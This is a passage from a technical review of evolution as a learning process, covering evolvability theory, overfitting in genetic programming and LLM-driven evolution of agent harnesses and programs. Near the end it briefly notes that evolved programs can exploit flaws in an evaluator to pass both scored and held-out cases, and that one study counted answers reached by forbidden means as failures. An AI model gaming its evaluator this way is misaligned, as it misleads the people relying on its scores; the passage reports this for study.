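- 011 gives s₂ + s₃ = 1, so s₃ = 1.

The subset is therefore x₁ and x₃. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset among n variables once there are n independent examples.

Scores give almost no help with this task. If all conditions are equally likely, any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of them, so every wrong parity function has a performance of 0. A candidate with one variable wrong scores the same as one with all of them wrong, so selection cannot favor the closer candidate.

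Candidates of other forms do little better. For any candidate with answers of ±1, the squares of its correlations with all the parity functions add up to 1, so at most 10,000 of those correlations can be 0.01 or larger in absolute value. There are about 10³⁰ parity functions of 100 variables, and a score near zero rules out at most 10,000 of them. This result holds for every representation and mutation procedure, and it does not depend on any unproved assumption about which computations are hard.

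If this showed that evolution is not a learner, it would show the same of most machine learning. Reyzin lists methods that have close analogues using only statistical queries, including gradient descent, support vector machines and k-means clustering. Only a few methods lack such an analogue, mainly variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing. Gaussian elimination can learn parity functions when the labels are correct, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn them when a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

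### Changing the fitness function or adding crossover

Feldman showed in *Robustness of Evolvability* that many details of Valiant's model don't affect which classes can evolve. For instance, the tolerance can stay fixed throughout the run, or selection can accept only variants close to the best. The choice of fitness function, however, does affect which classes can evolve.

Suppose candidates may give any answer between −1 and 1, and the fitness function is the average squared error, with lower values better. Since f² is always 1, this expands to:

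E[(f − h)²] = 1 − 2·E[f·h] + E[h²]

The middle term contains the correlation with the target, as before. The last term depends only on h and the distribution of conditions. If h is always +1 or −1, that term equals 1 and gives no information. If h can also take values between −1 and +1, the term gives information about the distribution that correlational queries cannot. Adding the errors of h and −h cancels the correlation and leaves 2 + 2·E[h²], while subtracting one from the other leaves only the correlation term.

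With squared error, evolution can learn whatever statistical query algorithms can, even when the distribution is unknown. Feldman also proved that any other non-linear loss is strictly more powerful than correlation. The designer's choice of score therefore affects what selection can learn, even when all the available scores have the same perfect solution.

In Valiant's original model, a run may have to accept small losses of performance on the way to the target. Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, proved that squared error also removes this need, for any class that statistical queries can learn over a fixed distribution. While the candidate is far from the target, a small pool of adjustments always contains one that points towards it, and adding a little of that adjustment reduces the error. Because performance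 never has to fall, a lineage can also follow a changing target without starting again.

Feldman notes that the procedure is closely related to projected gradient descent. The main difference in this setting is that gradient descent calculates the direction of improvement, while the evolutionary algorithm tries a pool of directions and keeps one that works.

Some classes can evolve under every distribution. Feldman's first example was singletons, rules that give +1 on a single condition, which evolve even with correlation as the score. Feldman later added conjunctions, using squared error as the score and a mutation procedure that slightly adjusts each variable's contribution.

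Valiant's model has mutation but no recombination. Kanade, whose work Reyzin summarises, allowed two parents to produce offspring together and showed that this corresponds to many learners making correlational queries at the same time. If such a group can learn a class in T rounds, the class can evolve in about T·log²(n/ε) generations. Recombination can therefore greatly reduce the number of generations needed, but it cannot make parity functions evolvable, because a polynomial number of learners can still make only a polynomial number of queries.

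### From the theorems to working algorithms

The theorems assume that selection measures performance against the true target, on fresh conditions from the true distribution. An evolvable class therefore passes the test of generalisation by definition. In practice, evaluators often reuse the same cases in every generation, so candidates can overfit them, and the score may also be a poor measure of the intended goal. Valiant's model allows for sampling error but not for either of these problems.

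The model also doesn't describe genetic programming as people use it. Feldman writes that results about the model are "not directly comparable" to work on genetic algorithms. Part of the reason, according to Valiant, is that practical evolutionary algorithms may choose mutations in response to particular inputs, they may start from a fixed configuration, and many evolve functions with real-valued outputs, which give more feedback than right or wrong.

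Code evolution departs even further from the model if the language model is given the individual test cases and their correct answers as well as the score. It could then recognise a parity problem and write a program that uses Gaussian elimination, so the parity limit would not apply. Classical genetic programming may fail even on classes that are evolvable in theory, because the proofs allow any mutation procedure that a computer can run efficiently, whereas classical genetic programming relies on simple random edits.

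Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, tested one such procedure on functions of 5 to 50 variables. In each generation they scored the variants on 1,000 random inputs, and they counted a run as a success if its performance exceeded 0.95 on 5,000 validation inputs. With all inputs equally likely, the procedure failed on parity functions at every size above five variables, as the theory would suggest. It succeeded on monotone conjunctions at every size, in little more than one generation on average.

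That speed is less impressive than it looks. If the target contains six or more variables, it gives +1 on at most 1 input in 64, so a rule that always gives −1 has a performance of about 0.97. A long conjunction can therefore pass the 0.95 threshold without containing the right variables.

Majority functions, which give +1 when at least half of their inputs are +1, were harder, and only 60% of runs succeeded with 50 variables. When Fidalgo and Ye rejected neutral mutations, every run with 20 or more variables failed, which supports Valiant's decision to allow neutral drift.

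Feldman's equivalence implies that majority functions are evolvable for a fixed distribution, though Fidalgo and Ye describe their evolvability as an open question. Majority functions are linear separators, which statistical queries can learn, so some mutation procedure must evolve them. The failed runs are evidence about the experiment's procedure, which usually built its candidates from ten variables at a time.

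### Selection and Bayesian updating

A simpler formal match is between selection and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of a very large population and has fitness wᵢ, then after fitness-proportionate selection its share is pᵢ·wᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ·wⱼ. Bayes' rule has the same form, with pᵢ as the prior probability of hypothesis i and wᵢ as its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. If two types start out equally common and have fitnesses of 3 and 1, their shares become 75% and 25%. Two equally probable hypotheses would end up with the same probabilities if the evidence were three times as likely under one as under the other. The match covers only fitness-proportionate selection, because mutation introduces candidates that had no prior probability, and tournament selection depends on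 the order of the scores rather than their ratios. The formula also works for any positive scores, whether or not they are likelihoods, so even when selection has concentrated a population on one design, the shares need not be sensible degrees of belief about anything.

### Whether evolution can get better at evolving

Valiant's theorems deal with one target at a time. He suggests that complex organisms arise through a succession of targets, with the outputs of already evolved rules serving as variables for the next layer of rules. Each layer has to be useful by itself. On this view, an organism's abilities combine what its ancestors learned through evolution with what it has learned in its own lifetime.

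Biologists often use "evolvability" in a different sense, for the capacity of a genome to produce useful variation. That capacity can evolve, because the effect of a mutation depends on how the organism develops, and past selection has shaped that development. Learning theory describes how a system can acquire knowledge from past experience through small adjustments and then use it to direct what it does later. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) propose that evolution can do the same, and that learning theory might therefore help explain how evolvability evolves, how ecological communities become organised, and how formerly separate organisms come to form a new kind of individual.

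For example, genes switch one another on and off through networks whose connection strengths are heritable. If the environment repeatedly favours two traits together, selection favours connections that make them appear together, and a single mutation can then change both. Hebbian learning, one of the oldest learning rules for neural networks, has a similar effect because it strengthens the connection between units that are active at the same time.

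A small example shows how a gene network could generalise or overfit. Suppose an organism has four traits, each + or −. In every environment the best values of traits 1 and 2 match each other, and so do the best values of traits 3 and 4. Three of the four possible environments have occurred so far.

| Environment | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Trait 3 | Trait 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (past) | + | + | + | + |
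| B (past) | + | + | − | − |
| C (past) | − | − | + | + |
| D (new) | − | − | − | − |

We can measure how strongly two traits go together by multiplying their values, counting + as 1 and − as −1, and averaging the products over the past environments. For traits 1 and 2 the average is 1, which reflects a real regularity. For traits 1 and 3 it is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −1/3. This negative link is accidental, because it disappears when environment D is included.

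Suppose for simplicity that selection moves each connection's strength towards this average. The connections within each pair then help the organism adapt to environment D, since one mutation can flip traits 1 and 2 together. The weaker connections between the pairs hinder adaptation, because they push traits 3 and 4 towards + when traits 1 and 2 are −. A network with only the connections within pairs has generalised, while one that also has the accidental connections between pairs has overfitted to past environments.

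A penalty on connections can remove the accidental ones. If the penalty reduces the strength of every connection by 0.4, to a minimum of zero, connections within pairs fall from 1 to 0.6 and those between pairs disappear. Noise in the environment weakens both kinds. If each trait's best value flips independently with a probability of 10%, every average shrinks to 64% of what it was, and the accidental connections, which were already weak, become harder for selection to pick up.

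In *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated the evolution of gene networks in environments that switched among several targets with a common structure. They then tested whether the networks could also produce related targets that selection had never favoured. Some networks could, while others overfitted their past environments. Environmental noise and a pressure for simpler development both improved generalisation, as noisy training data and penalties on complexity do in machine learning.

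The learning account does not require natural selection to have foresight. Useful connections spread because they helped in past environments, and their value in a new one is a by-product, much as a spam filter fitted to old emails can work on new ones. This answers a common objection to any account of this kind, which is that natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future usefulness.

In *Evolution and Learning*, a published response to Watson and Szathmáry, Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) connect Hebbian learning with the mechanisms of mutation, including gene fusion. If genes that work together are also more likely to fuse, mutation is not blind in the way that classical evolutionary algorithms assume. A simulation that only adjusts the connections between genes at random would omit this tendency.

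The benefit also depends on new environments resembling the old ones. If the next environment in the example favoured + − + −, the connections within pairs would become a handicap, because they make traits 1 and 2 hard to separate. Kouvaris and colleagues built a common structure into their targets, so their simulations show that evolution can exploit such a structure when it exists. Field biologists would have to find out how often natural environments have one.

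## Whether evolved solutions work on cases they were not scored on

Valiant's guarantee that evolved rules generalise does not cover evaluators that reuse a limited set of cases. When using such an evaluator, the designer has to test the evolved solution on held-out cases.

In some studies, nearly all of the improvement on scored cases carries over to new cases, but in others very little does.

### Early results on the scored cases alone

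Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues recall in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure* (2006) that early genetic programming researchers often computed fitness and reported results on the same data set, without testing the evolved programs on new cases. They think this was justifiable at first because the toy problems were only meant to illustrate what the method could do. Some of these problems left no other cases to test. A Boolean multiplexer, for example, uses some of its inputs to choose which of the others to pass on. With 11 inputs it has 2,048 possible input combinations, so an evaluator can score a program on all of them, and a program with a perfect score is correct.

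Reporting results on data used during the evolutionary run is unsafe when the designer has only a sample of the possible cases. Machine learning researchers had long regarded this practice as flawed, but Gagné and colleagues complained in 2006 that researchers in evolutionary computation were still doing it.

### Three remedies for overfitting

One remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The algorithm computes fitness on the training cases and uses a second group, the validation set, to choose which program to keep from the run. The designer measures that program on the test cases, which must not influence the choice. The drawback is that fewer cases are left for computing fitness. Gagné and colleagues had 699 breast cancer cases, which left about 420 for fitness, 210 for validation and 70 for the final test.

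Another remedy, parsimony pressure, favours short programs. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, give the usual formula:

f_sel(k) = f(k) − c · s(k)

Here f(k) is the original score of program k, s(k) is its size, and c sets the strength of the pressure. Suppose one program gets 90 cases right with 50 nodes and another gets 88 right with 10 nodes. With c = 0.01, the longer program scores higher, 89.5 to 87.9. With c = 0.1, the shorter one scores higher, 87 to 85. With c = 5, a program with a single node that gets only 60 cases right scores higher than both. Gagné and colleagues avoided choosing c by comparing sizes only when two programs had the same error rate.

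With random sampling, the evaluator scores each generation on a different subset of the training cases, or in the extreme version on a single case. A program that fits chance patterns in one subset loses its advantage when the subset changes. The algorithm still uses the whole training set to choose the final program.

### What the remedies achieved

Gagné and colleagues tried validation sets and parsimony pressure, separately and together, on six problems that each had two possible answers. They made 100 runs for every setting, and each run evolved 1,000 programs for 100 generations. The table gives the mean error rates without either remedy, alongside the error rates of a rule that always gives the more common answer. The last column shows the improvement over that rule on held-out cases divided by the improvement on scored cases.

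| Data set | Cases | Error of the constant rule | Error on scored cases | Error on held-out cases | Improvement carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 34.5% | 1.7% | 3.4% | 95% |
| Contraceptive use | 1,473 | 42.7% | 26.3% | 31.2% | 70% |
| Credit approval | 1,000 | 30.0% | 22.7% | 29.3% | 10% |
| Radar signals | 351 | 35.9% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 80% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 34.9% | 19.9% | 25.2% | 65% |
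| Spam | 4,601 | 39.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 97% |

The programs always did worse on held-out cases than on scored cases, which indicates some overfitting, but on five of the data sets they had still learned a good deal. The credit programs had learned almost nothing that carried over to held-out cases, since approving every applicant would have been nearly as accurate. The scored cases alone would have made their improvement look ten times as large as it was.

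Neither remedy changed the held-out error much. With both in use, it stayed within one percentage point of the original on every data set. The programs did shrink, from an average of 83 nodes to 6.5 on the breast cancer data and from 175 to 55 on the credit approval data. Results also varied less from run to run on four of the six data sets.

Selecting programs on a validation set could overfit that set too. On the radar data, the selected programs had an error of 7.5% on the validation cases and 11.3% on the test cases. Gagné and colleagues suspect that so many programs were tested on the validation set in each generation that some did well by chance.

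Žegklitz and Pošík (2015), in *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, compared nine methods on six other data sets, with 96 runs of each. Some used validation sets, some used random sampling and some used both. The standard method, which uses all the training data for everything, was best or tied for best on all six.

Random sampling with one case per generation did especially badly. On breast cancer diagnosis, its median held-out error was 31.0%, against 7.6% for the standard method. Its error on the training cases was 31.8%, so it avoided overfitting only by barely fitting the data. Earlier experiments by other researchers had found the technique very effective, and Žegklitz and Pošík conclude that its value depends on the data.

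Their standard runs also had little overfitting to reduce. The median program had a dozen nodes or fewer, and on most of the data sets its held-out error was close to its training error. The exception was a data set on forest fires, where the task was to predict the burned area. The median training error there was 0.000 and the median held-out error was 2.13, but none of the remedies for overfitting did significantly better.

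### Why program length and overfitting are different things

Programs in genetic programming tend to grow without a matching gain in fitness, which researchers call bloat. Dabhi and Chaudhary report evidence that bloat and overfitting are independent, so removing one does not necessarily remove the other, even though a long program has more room to store chance patterns in the data. Žegklitz and Pošík also cite work in which overfitting occurred without bloat.

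The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. Adding 0·x·x·x to x² + x + 1 makes the program longer but leaves every answer the same, so it cannot cause overfitting. A shorter program, however, can be wrong. If programs may also use absolute values, |x| + x + 1 gives the right answers at all three scored points and needs six nodes, while the target needs seven. Selecting for short programs would favour this wrong formula, which gives 5 at x = 2 instead of 7.

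How a program behaves matters more to its performance on new data than how long it is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression*, compared two sets of features for predicting the course of diabetes. One set contained every sum of three variables and the other every product of three, so the features were equal in number and size. The products fitted the training data better but did much worse on the test data. A linear model built on products can fit individual patients more closely because it is not limited to linear functions of the original variables, as a model built on sums is.

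They proposed measuring sharpness, the rise in training loss when the features change slightly. The loss was very sensitive to such changes for the products but not for the sums. They then evolved features for both low error and low sharpness. On 58 real data sets, this controlled overfitting better than standard genetic programming and six other measures of complexity. A version that combined several evolved models also outperformed nine tuned alternatives, including XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

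### Thompson's evolved circuit

The unseen cases can also be physical conditions. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, a 1996 paper by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes a circuit that evolved on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose internal connections can be changed by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish two tones by outputting a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

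The tones were square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, which repeat every thousandth and every ten-thousandth of a second. An engineer would normally time them with a clock, but Thompson provided only a 10 × 10 block of logic cells that each react within billionths of a second.

The population held 50 circuits. For each one, the evaluator configured the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. A circuit scored higher the more this average differed between the two tones. The run took two to three weeks for about 5,000 generations. By about generation 4,100, the output had no visible errors.

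Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit stopped working properly when Thompson disabled them. The design depended on physical details of that piece of silicon. Its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, and it did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. It worked across the temperature range of roughly 10°C that the laboratory went through during the run, but performed worse outside it.

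The circuit had overfitted the chip and the room it evolved in. It handled new bursts of the two tones because every evaluation had included such bursts. About 100 more generations on the new part of the chip restored perfect output, so the design was still useful there.

In later experiments, Thompson scored each circuit on several chips at once. The chips came from different factories and were at different temperatures, so that a design that relied on one chip would score badly. In 2000, Thompson and Paul Layzell reported a circuit evolved this way that worked on different chips and over a wide range of temperatures.

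### DarwinX and its perfect score

Recent systems evolve much larger programs, but the same problem arises. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) evolved the harness of an AI agent at Salesforce, which is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model. The model itself stayed fixed. In one experiment, the evaluator scored harnesses on subsets of 94 command-line tasks from the TerminalWorld benchmark. The researchers then gave the final harness one attempt at each of 41 other tasks.

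During the run, the score rose from 0.505 to 1.000, a gain of 49.5 percentage points. On the held-out tasks, the evolved harness solved 28 of 41 (68.3%) and the original solved 25 (61.0%), a gain of 7.3 points, about 15% as large. The comparison is rough because the subsets of scored tasks changed during the run.

Three extra tasks are too few to show that evolution helped. The reported p-value is 0.45, so a difference at least this large would arise 45% of the time if the two harnesses were equally good. With a different language model, the number of solved tasks rose from 20 to 23, but three of the original harness's failures were infrastructure errors that nobody reran. A harness from before the TerminalWorld search also solved 28.

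Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search overfitted to its score, and argue that a varied population limited the damage. Four high-scoring specialists solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 held-out tasks, each a different set, and the merged harness solved 28. This is consistent with their explanation, but the merged harness beat the best specialist by only one task.

Their experiment with web browsing had a very different outcome. They evolved the harness on 300 synthetic tasks judged by a language model, then tested it on 1,260 real tasks with automatic checks. The success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting any answer reached by forbidden means as a failure. On Gmail, which had no counterpart among the synthetic tasks, it rose from 25.0% to 98.3%. However, the synthetic tasks did include a counterpart to a related application for Gmail accounts and contacts.

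The original agent was built for coding and used a browser poorly. An existing browser harness with the same language model scored 86.1%, so much of the gain brought the agent up to a standard that others had already reached. It was still a real gain on new tasks. Scores on the full synthetic set stayed far from perfect during this run, with two intermediate harnesses at 38.4% and 34.4%, compared with 19.7% at the start.

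On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, DarwinX's score rose from 75.5% to 83.2%. The gain is on the same 89 tasks that guided selection, much as in early genetic programming. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gain as a measure of how far a search can improve on known tasks.

### Two studies in which held-out performance kept pace

Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, describes RoboPhD, a system in which a coding agent reads the results of earlier candidates and then writes new ones. Each candidate is a Python program that calls language models to do one of two tasks. In DS-1000, the program solves data-science programming problems, with 100 available during evolution and 900 held out. In PaperFindingBench, it finds scientific papers that match a request, with 66 requests available during evolution and 267 held out.

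The example pool was small enough for a program to memorise, and the coding agent could see the correct answers. RoboPhD draws a new random batch of 14 or 20 examples in each round and ranks programs by how they compare over many rounds. Borthwick also repeatedly told the coding agent that the goal was to do well on unseen problems.

Borthwick then measured held-out performance at several points in four runs. The dollar amounts are the target costs per problem.

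| Run | Starting program | First evolved program | Leader at round 6 | Leader at round 11 | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperFindingBench, $0.355 | 0.048 | 0.255 | 0.421 | 0.424 | 0.470 |
| PaperFindingBench, $0.063 | 0.048 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| DS-1000, $0.16 | 0.691 | 0.721 | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| DS-1000, $0.08 | 0.694 | 0.763 | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.844 |

Held-out performance rose at all 15 steps (one run already had its final program by round 11). This is good evidence that the searches did not reach a point where further evolution made the programs worse on new cases. It does not show how much the programs overfitted, because Borthwick reports no training scores with these figures, which could have risen faster than held-out performance.

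Selection did not produce all of the improvement either. The coding agent wrote the first evolved program after seeing the starting program's results once, before selection had any effect. That step accounts for 17% to 83% of the total gain, depending on the run. Later programs also spent more on language models. In the first run in the table, the cost per request rose from $0.0006 to $0.278.

The AgenticEvolve experiments allow a more direct comparison, because Peng and colleagues report both hidden scores and results on unseen instances. In the bin-packing task, items arrive one at a time, and the evaluator scored each program on 100 sequences of 120 items that were hidden from the agents. The agents had information about how these sequences were generated, however, and could generate any number of their own.

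Programs were measured by the percentage of bins they used beyond a theoretical minimum. Best Fit, the standard rule that every run started from, uses 6.6% extra on the hidden sequences and 5.8% extra on a separate set of 20 published instances. Programs evolved with three different language models averaged 3.4%, 4.5% and 3.7% on the hidden sequences and 2.9%, 4.1% and 3.1% on the published instances. Between about 80% and 95% of the improvement over Best Fit carried over to the published instances.

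The evolved scheduling programs also did almost as well on new simulations as on the ones used to score them. The score was average lateness relative to a published rule, so lower was better. The programs averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 on the scored simulations and between 0.84 and 0.86 on the new ones. The new simulations had different streams of jobs but the same five workshop scenarios, so these results do not show whether the programs would work in a differently organised workshop.

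Peng and colleagues also tested whether AgenticEvolve could recover twelve equations from data. The formulas it selected were accurate enough on data from outside the original domain for all twelve equations, while those from PySR, a conventional genetic programming system, were accurate enough for only one. PySR's formulas were also accurate enough on in-domain test data for only one equation, so its main difficulty was finding a good formula at all. Each system had one run per equation. For one of the twelve, AgenticEvolve's formula was accurate on new data even though it had the wrong structure.

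### Why some improvements carry over and others do not

Like the coin-tossing classifiers earlier, the best of many candidates can score well by luck, especially when there are few cases. Suppose 1,000 independent candidates each have a true success rate of 60%. If the evaluator uses 20 cases, there is a 97% chance that at least one candidate gets 18 or more right, an apparent success rate of at least 90%. With 1,000 cases, the best score would typically be about 65%. Real candidates are often near-copies of one another, which weakens the effect, but selection also happens again in every generation.

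This helps explain the small gap on the spam data, which had the most cases. It also fits the bin-packing results, where the evaluator scored only about 90 programs per run and the agents could practise on fresh sequences. But it does not explain why RoboPhD kept improving on new cases while DarwinX's command-line harness barely did, since RoboPhD's pools of 66 and 100 examples were about the same size as DarwinX's 94 tasks.

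The starting point is a likelier explanation. RoboPhD began with programs that made one or two calls to a cheap model, and DarwinX's browser agent began with little ability to use a browser. Early improvements to a poor program, such as checking an answer before submitting it, tend to help on every case. The command-line agent, however, started out solving 61% of the held-out tasks, close to the 66% that the best existing agent in the comparison solved. Once a search runs out of general improvements, it can still raise its score by fitting the particular cases it is scored on. No experiment here varied the starting point alone, so this is a conjecture.

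A search is more likely to fit chance patterns when its data are noisy. The equations that AgenticEvolve recovered fitted their data almost exactly, with errors as small as about one part in 10¹⁴, so there was little noise to fit. An application form only partly predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and the credit programs appear to have fitted much of the unpredictable part. AI agents add another source of noise, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so selection can favour a harness that was only lucky.

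The variety of the cases used for scoring determines which new cases a good score is evidence about. Thompson's first circuit worked across the temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, and the later one worked more widely because the evaluator tested it under more conditions. Scoring on more bursts of the same two tones on the same chip would not have widened the range of conditions in which the circuit worked.

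The case for diversity within the population is weaker. DarwinX's merged harness beat its specialists by at least one task, but the browser experiment produced a much larger gain even though the system rejected every merge it tried. Zhang and colleagues say that isolating the effect of merging would need a controlled comparison.

Evolved programs therefore often generalise, in that they do better on new cases of the same kind than the program or simple rule they replace. They usually do worse on new cases than on the ones they were scored on, and this drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of the improvement over what they replaced. A good score on many varied cases, or on fresh cases in every round, is much stronger evidence of generalisation than a perfect score after a long search on a few dozen noisy cases.

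Held-out cases can miss a faulty program if the same evaluator scores them. New cases reveal a program that fitted the old ones by accident, but a flaw in how the evaluator measures success affects both sets, so a program that exploits the flaw can pass both. This is a danger in automatic program repair and in tuning code for graphics processors.

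## How efficient the search is, and what the population retains

Selection can make a search efficient only if the scores of tested candidates carry some information about untested ones. The claim that evolution searches efficiently therefore depends on the claim that it gathers useful information as it goes. If either claim is true, an evolutionary algorithm should beat blind sampling when both test the same number of candidates.

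According to *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026), David Goldberg, a supporter of evolutionary algorithms, argued that traditional optimisation methods work well only on narrow classes of problems, while evolutionary algorithms do well across a wider range. A theorem from the 1990s limits how broadly that argument can apply.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

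Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible fitness function on a finite search space. The result holds for any performance measure based on the scores found after a given number of tests, not counting repeated tests of the same candidate. It covers random search and even an algorithm that always moves to the worst neighbour.

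A small example shows why. Three candidates, A, B and C, have the scores 1, 2 and 3 in some unknown order, and the aim is to test the best one as soon as possible. One algorithm always tests A, then B, then C. The other, which is adaptive, tests A first, then C if A scores 1 and B otherwise. The table gives the number of tests each needs to reach the candidate that scores 3.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order | Adaptive rule |
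|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The adaptive rule saves one test in the first row but needs an extra one in the second. After A scores 1, B and C are equally likely to be the best candidate, so A's result doesn't help choose which to test next.

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

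Now suppose that A, B and C lie in a row, and that the scores of neighbours never differ by more than 1. Only the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 are left. The fixed order still needs two tests on average, but the adaptive rule needs only 1.5, because a poor score at A now means C is the best candidate.

*On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, builds on a sharper version of the theorem. If every function in a set is equally likely, all algorithms tie on that set if and only if it is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. The six orders in the table form such a set, but the two smooth ones do not, because swapping the scores of B and C turns 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 2, which breaks the rule about neighbours.

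Closed sets are rare. Three candidates and three possible scores give 27 functions and about 134 million non-empty sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint give a formula by which only 1,023 of those sets are closed. They recognise that this rarity proves little, because the closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. Their better argument is that real problems usually limit how sharply the score can change between neighbouring candidates, or how many local optima there can be. They prove that a set with either limit is not closed if the limit is below the maximum that shuffling could produce.

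*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) describes a class of problems on which no local search can beat blind search. The class consists of one ordinary problem and every version of it made by shuffling the scores among the possible solutions. If the ordinary problem is planning a delivery route, nobody needs to solve most of the shuffled versions, because in them a route's score has nothing to do with its length, and swapping two stops might turn the best route into the worst.

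However, structure does not guarantee that selection will help. Parity functions and monotone conjunctions are both highly structured, but only the conjunctions can evolve in Valiant's model.

The theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that is best on all problems, but it doesn't settle which one is best on the problems people have. Wolpert and Macready say that performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the distribution of problems it is used on. They also warn against generalising from results on a few sample problems, and that warning applies to every experiment below.

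### Populations and probability models

The population is the simplest thing a run can retain. It stores whole candidates, and the frequency of their features holds implicit information about the search space. If 40 of 50 surviving bit strings have a 1 in the third position, most of their offspring will have one too.

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms store that information explicitly in a probability model of good candidates, which replaces mutation and crossover. In each generation, the algorithm draws candidates from the model, scores them, selects the best and refits the model to those. It can then discard the candidates, because the model retains all the information the next generation uses.

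The form of the model determines what the run retains. Suppose the four best strings in a generation are 111, 111, 001 and 000. A model with a separate probability for each position records that the third bit is 1 in 75% of them, and that the first and second bits are each 1 in half of them. It does not record that the first two bits always match, so they will differ in about half of the strings it generates next. A model that also stores how pairs of bits vary together would keep the pattern, much as the gene networks of Kouvaris and colleagues kept links between traits. It would also be more likely to record accidental patterns, particularly with only four strings to fit.

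### The covariance matrix in CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, is a widely used method for candidates that are lists of real numbers. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets out how it works. Each generation, the algorithm draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution:

x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the distribution and σ is the overall step size. The covariance matrix C sets the distribution's shape. Its diagonal entries set how much each variable varies, and its other entries set how strongly pairs of variables vary together. In the simpler evolution strategies described earlier, C is fixed so that steps are equally likely in every direction.

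After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, with more weight on those that rank higher. It then updates the matrix. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the update in *Natural Gradient Interpretation of Rank-One Update in CMA-ES* (2024) comes to:

C_new = (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · p·pᵀ + c_μ · Σ wᵢ · yᵢ·yᵢᵀ

The first term keeps most of the old matrix. The last term adds information from the current generation. In it, yᵢ is the step from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ. The matrix yᵢ·yᵢᵀ contains the squares of the step's components and the products of each pair. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ set how quickly new information replaces old.

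For example, suppose C covers two variables, starting with variances of 1 and no correlation, and the two best steps are (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the steps have equal weights, c_μ = 0.2 and c₁ = 0, both variances rise to 1.3 and the covariance rises from 0 to 0.4. In the next generation, steps that change both variables in the same direction will typically be about 37% longer than steps that change them in opposite directions.

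The middle term uses the evolution path p, a running total of the centre's moves in which older moves count for less. The last term doesn't depend on a step's sign, so (2, 1) and (−2, −1) give the same matrix. The sign does affect the path's length, because moves in the same direction add up while moves back and forth cancel out. *Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) interprets the last term as fitting a distribution to the selected candidates, and the path as a record of the correlation between consecutive successful steps.

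Over many generations the matrix comes to describe the shape of the fitness function around the current centre. For example, the function x² + 100y² forms a long, narrow valley. A step in y from its minimum raises the function a hundred times as much as an equal step in x, so a good distribution for minimising it produces steps ten times as long in x as in y. In general, the target is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, up to a constant factor. Hansen shows that with this matrix, searching a stretched quadratic valley is equivalent to searching a round bowl. Experiments strongly support the assumption that this matrix is the best choice, but there is no rigorous proof.

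The covariance matrix in CMA-ES clearly retains information that helps later search. A quadratic valley has the same shape everywhere, so a matrix adapted in one place improves steps in places the algorithm has never visited, or in another problem with the same curvature. A run restarted with the original matrix would have to adapt it to the shape again. CMA-ES adapts the matrix using only the ranking of the candidates. On less regular functions, the shape changes from place to place, so the information is local and temporary. With learning rates that add up to 0.2, a generation's contribution to the matrix shrinks to about 11% of its original size after ten more generations.

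### Evolution against repeated sampling from a language model

The obvious alternative to evolving code with a language model is to ask the model for many independent programs and keep the best. Those programs already draw on the model's knowledge of programming, so a tie would show that the evolutionary run had added little to that knowledge. Evolution could still be better than generating programs at random.

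Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) made this comparison in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine of the mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve work. The methods included the open-source system ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. Each had $20 per problem, the same family of Gemini models and the same minimal task description.

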